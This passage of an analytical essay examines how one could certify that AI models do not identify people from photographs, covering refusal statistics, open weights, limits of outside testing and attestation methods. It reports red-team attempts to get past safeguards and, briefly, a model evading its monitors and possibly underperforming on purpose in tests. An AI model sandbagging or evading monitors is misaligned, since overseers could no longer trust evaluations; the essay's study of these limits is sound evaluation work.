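| Qwen3-VL | 1% | 87% | 88% |

GPT-5 looks like the least able of the five in the middle column, but about as good as the best in the last column. The 91% may be somewhat too high, because GPT-5 may have refused the harder questions. Dividing its overall score by the share of questions it answered gives only about 84%, a gap that may come from how the paper averages its tasks. Even 84% would mean that refusals accounted for most of GPT-5's low score.

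Refusal rates also changed with reasoning length and language, which have nothing to do with privacy. GPT-5 refused 30% of the tasks when set to reason briefly and 68% when set to reason at length. At the middle setting, it refused 43% of tasks in English and 56% in Chinese. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision refused 8% in English and 28% in Chinese. Anyone certifying a refusal rate would therefore have to state the language and the settings.

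The 40 people are invented, so no model could have learned their names in training. The benchmark measures how well models connect material the user supplies, and many of the clues are documents, not faces. It does not test whether a model would name a real person from memory.

### When anyone can download the weights

Qwen3-VL hardly ever refused, and anyone can download it. Stronger refusal training would do little to stop a determined user, who could either retrain the model to answer or bypass the chatbot and compare embeddings from its image encoder.

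When someone downloads a model, the filters and logs stay on the provider's computers. The licence may forbid face recognition, but the provider will rarely learn that somebody has broken it. Any fault also stays in the downloaded copy until its owner chooses to replace that copy.

A company that hosts a model can promise to refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, because it controls those actions. If it publishes the weights, promising that nobody will use them to identify people means promising how strangers will behave. The Texas exemption depends on how a model is used, so a publisher relying on it has the same problem. Hosted weights can also be stolen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company encrypts stored copies of that model, mainly because of the model's hacking ability.

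Publishing a model's weights does make claims about it easier to check. A researcher who has the weights can directly measure how well the embeddings distinguish strangers, which nobody can do through a chat window. Outsiders therefore have the most difficulty examining the models that providers can control best.

### What an outside tester can establish

Suppose a tester sends a hosted chatbot 3,000 photographs, asks who is in each, and never gets a name. By the 3/n rule of thumb, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate of identification is below 0.1%. The rule comes from the chance of such a result, which is (1 − p)^3000 if the true rate is p and the trials are independent. The highest rate that would still produce it 5% of the time is the solution of

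(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / 3000 = 0.1%.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A rate of 0.1% still allows up to 1,000 identifications in every million such requests.

Even this limit depends on careful trials. If the tester used 30 photographs with 100 wordings each, and success depends mainly on the photograph, the test is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and the limit rises to about 10%. Photographs of people whom the model could not have named anyway don't test its refusals. If half the photographs are like this, only 1,500 trials count, and the limit doubles to 0.2%. Photographs of celebrities avoid that problem, but a model might refuse to name celebrities more reliably than local politicians. The result also applies only to the service as it was on the day of the test.

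The figure applies only to requests drawn in the same way as the tester's, so it does not carry over to people who search for failures. Someone who finds a request that works can publish it or send it again with other photographs, and the failure rate for that kind of request may be close to 100%. Persistence alone can also succeed. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 1,000 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. At the 5% that o3 showed on adversarial requests, 20 attempts would give a 64% chance.

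OpenAI accounts for this in one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra's resistance to misuse. An attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. In a note on its separate tests of the model's alignment, the company warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Results also differ between testers. Anthropic hired outside firms to look for ways around Fable 5.1's safeguards against cyberattacks. One of them, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. If those prompts had been a random sample of requests, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 450 in a million. Another firm, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker on 200 questions of its own and got useful information for two of them. The firms tested different tasks, so their results do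 not conflict, but neither result can be used as the model's failure rate.

Retraining makes the earlier trials irrelevant, as the add-on to Marshalkin's age estimator did, because the tester never examined the retrained model.

It is also hard to test what a model can do, as opposed to what it agrees to do, because the model may deliberately underperform. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could do this in evaluations without being caught. A low score for matching faces in conversation might therefore understate a model's ability. According to OpenAI's summary of METR's work on o3, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks outsiders can give only limited assurances by testing a finished model. It suggests testing models during development as well.

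### What a developer could attest instead

A developer could also offer evidence about how it made the model or runs the service, but each kind supports a narrower claim than "this model does not identify people".

| Evidence | Property certified | Trust still required |
|---|---|---|
| Records of data and purpose | what the developer states that it used, and why | that the records are true and complete |
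| Cryptographic proof of training | that a stated procedure, run on a fixed set of files, produced these weights | that the files are what the developer says they are |
| Secure hardware | that a particular program ran on a particular chip | the chip's maker, and that nobody has tampered with it |
| Audit with legal penalties | that the company's practice matched its claims when the auditor looked | the auditor's independence and access, and a regulator willing to act |

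Records take little effort to keep, but published ones can be too general to help. The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of the data used to train a general-purpose model. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra says the company obtained private text, images, video and audio from third parties, covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts". A reader cannot tell from this whether the images include faces sorted by person, the kind of data that helped the age estimator most. A record of purpose is mainly useful for enforcing a purpose test, but a more detailed record of the data would at least give a court something to compare with the company's files.

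A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the developer's account of the training. The developer first publishes a commitment to the training data, a short code that it cannot later match to different files. It then trains the model and computes a proof that the stated procedure, applied to the committed files, produces the published weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, anyone can check it without seeing the photographs. Such a proof could show that the developer added the noise that differential privacy requires, whereas a privacy audit can only try to disprove this. It could also show that a certain file was not in the training set, although a cropped copy of the same portrait would count as a different file.

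Computing time is the main obstacle to proofs of training. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported that their system, Kaizen, took 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 pictures for a network with 10 million parameters. One pass through a million photographs takes 62,500 such steps, or about 21 months of proving. Checking the finished proof takes a fraction of a second. Another system, zkDL, took less than a second per step for a network of about the same size, so proving time depends heavily on the design, and newer systems may be faster. Qwen3-VL-8B has 800 times as many parameters as these networks, so if Kaizen's proving time grew in proportion, a single step would take more than eight days. Proofs of training are therefore much closer to practical use for a small face model than for a chatbot.

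Even if the proof were free to produce, it would leave two gaps. The developer could scrape photos from the web, label them "consented selfies" and commit to them, and the proof would still be valid. And even if a proof showed that a network was trained only to estimate age, its embeddings could still be used to tell strangers apart.

Secure hardware takes less computation because the chip runs the program in the ordinary way. It isolates the program, computes a code that identifies it, and signs a statement that this program is running, using a key that the manufacturer built in. This could help support promises about a service. A photo app, for example, could show that its servers run a program that deletes each embedding at once, as Meta said in *Zellmer* that Facebook did. But somebody still has to read the program and confirm that it does what the company says. Researchers have also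 broken several designs of this kind, sometimes with physical access to the machine, which the company making the promise usually has.

The same technique could give a developer some control over weights that leave its premises. The developer could encrypt the weights so that they run only on chips that also run its filter. Customers could then use the model on their own premises, but could not retrain it or read its embeddings without the developer's permission. This protection would end permanently if anyone extracted an unencrypted copy.

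Audits can check things that no proof about the model's weights can, such as whether a company keeps a gallery, who can search it and what happened to last year's selfies. An auditor with full logs can examine every request instead of a sample of 3,000. Keeping those logs reduces privacy, because a record detailed enough to reveal an improper search may have to include the photographs that users sent. The auditor also sees only the systems that the company discloses. Legal penalties give the company a reason to disclose all of them only if a false statement is likely to be discovered and the penalty exceeds what the company gains from it. Neither audits nor penalties affect an anonymous user who has downloaded a copy of the model.
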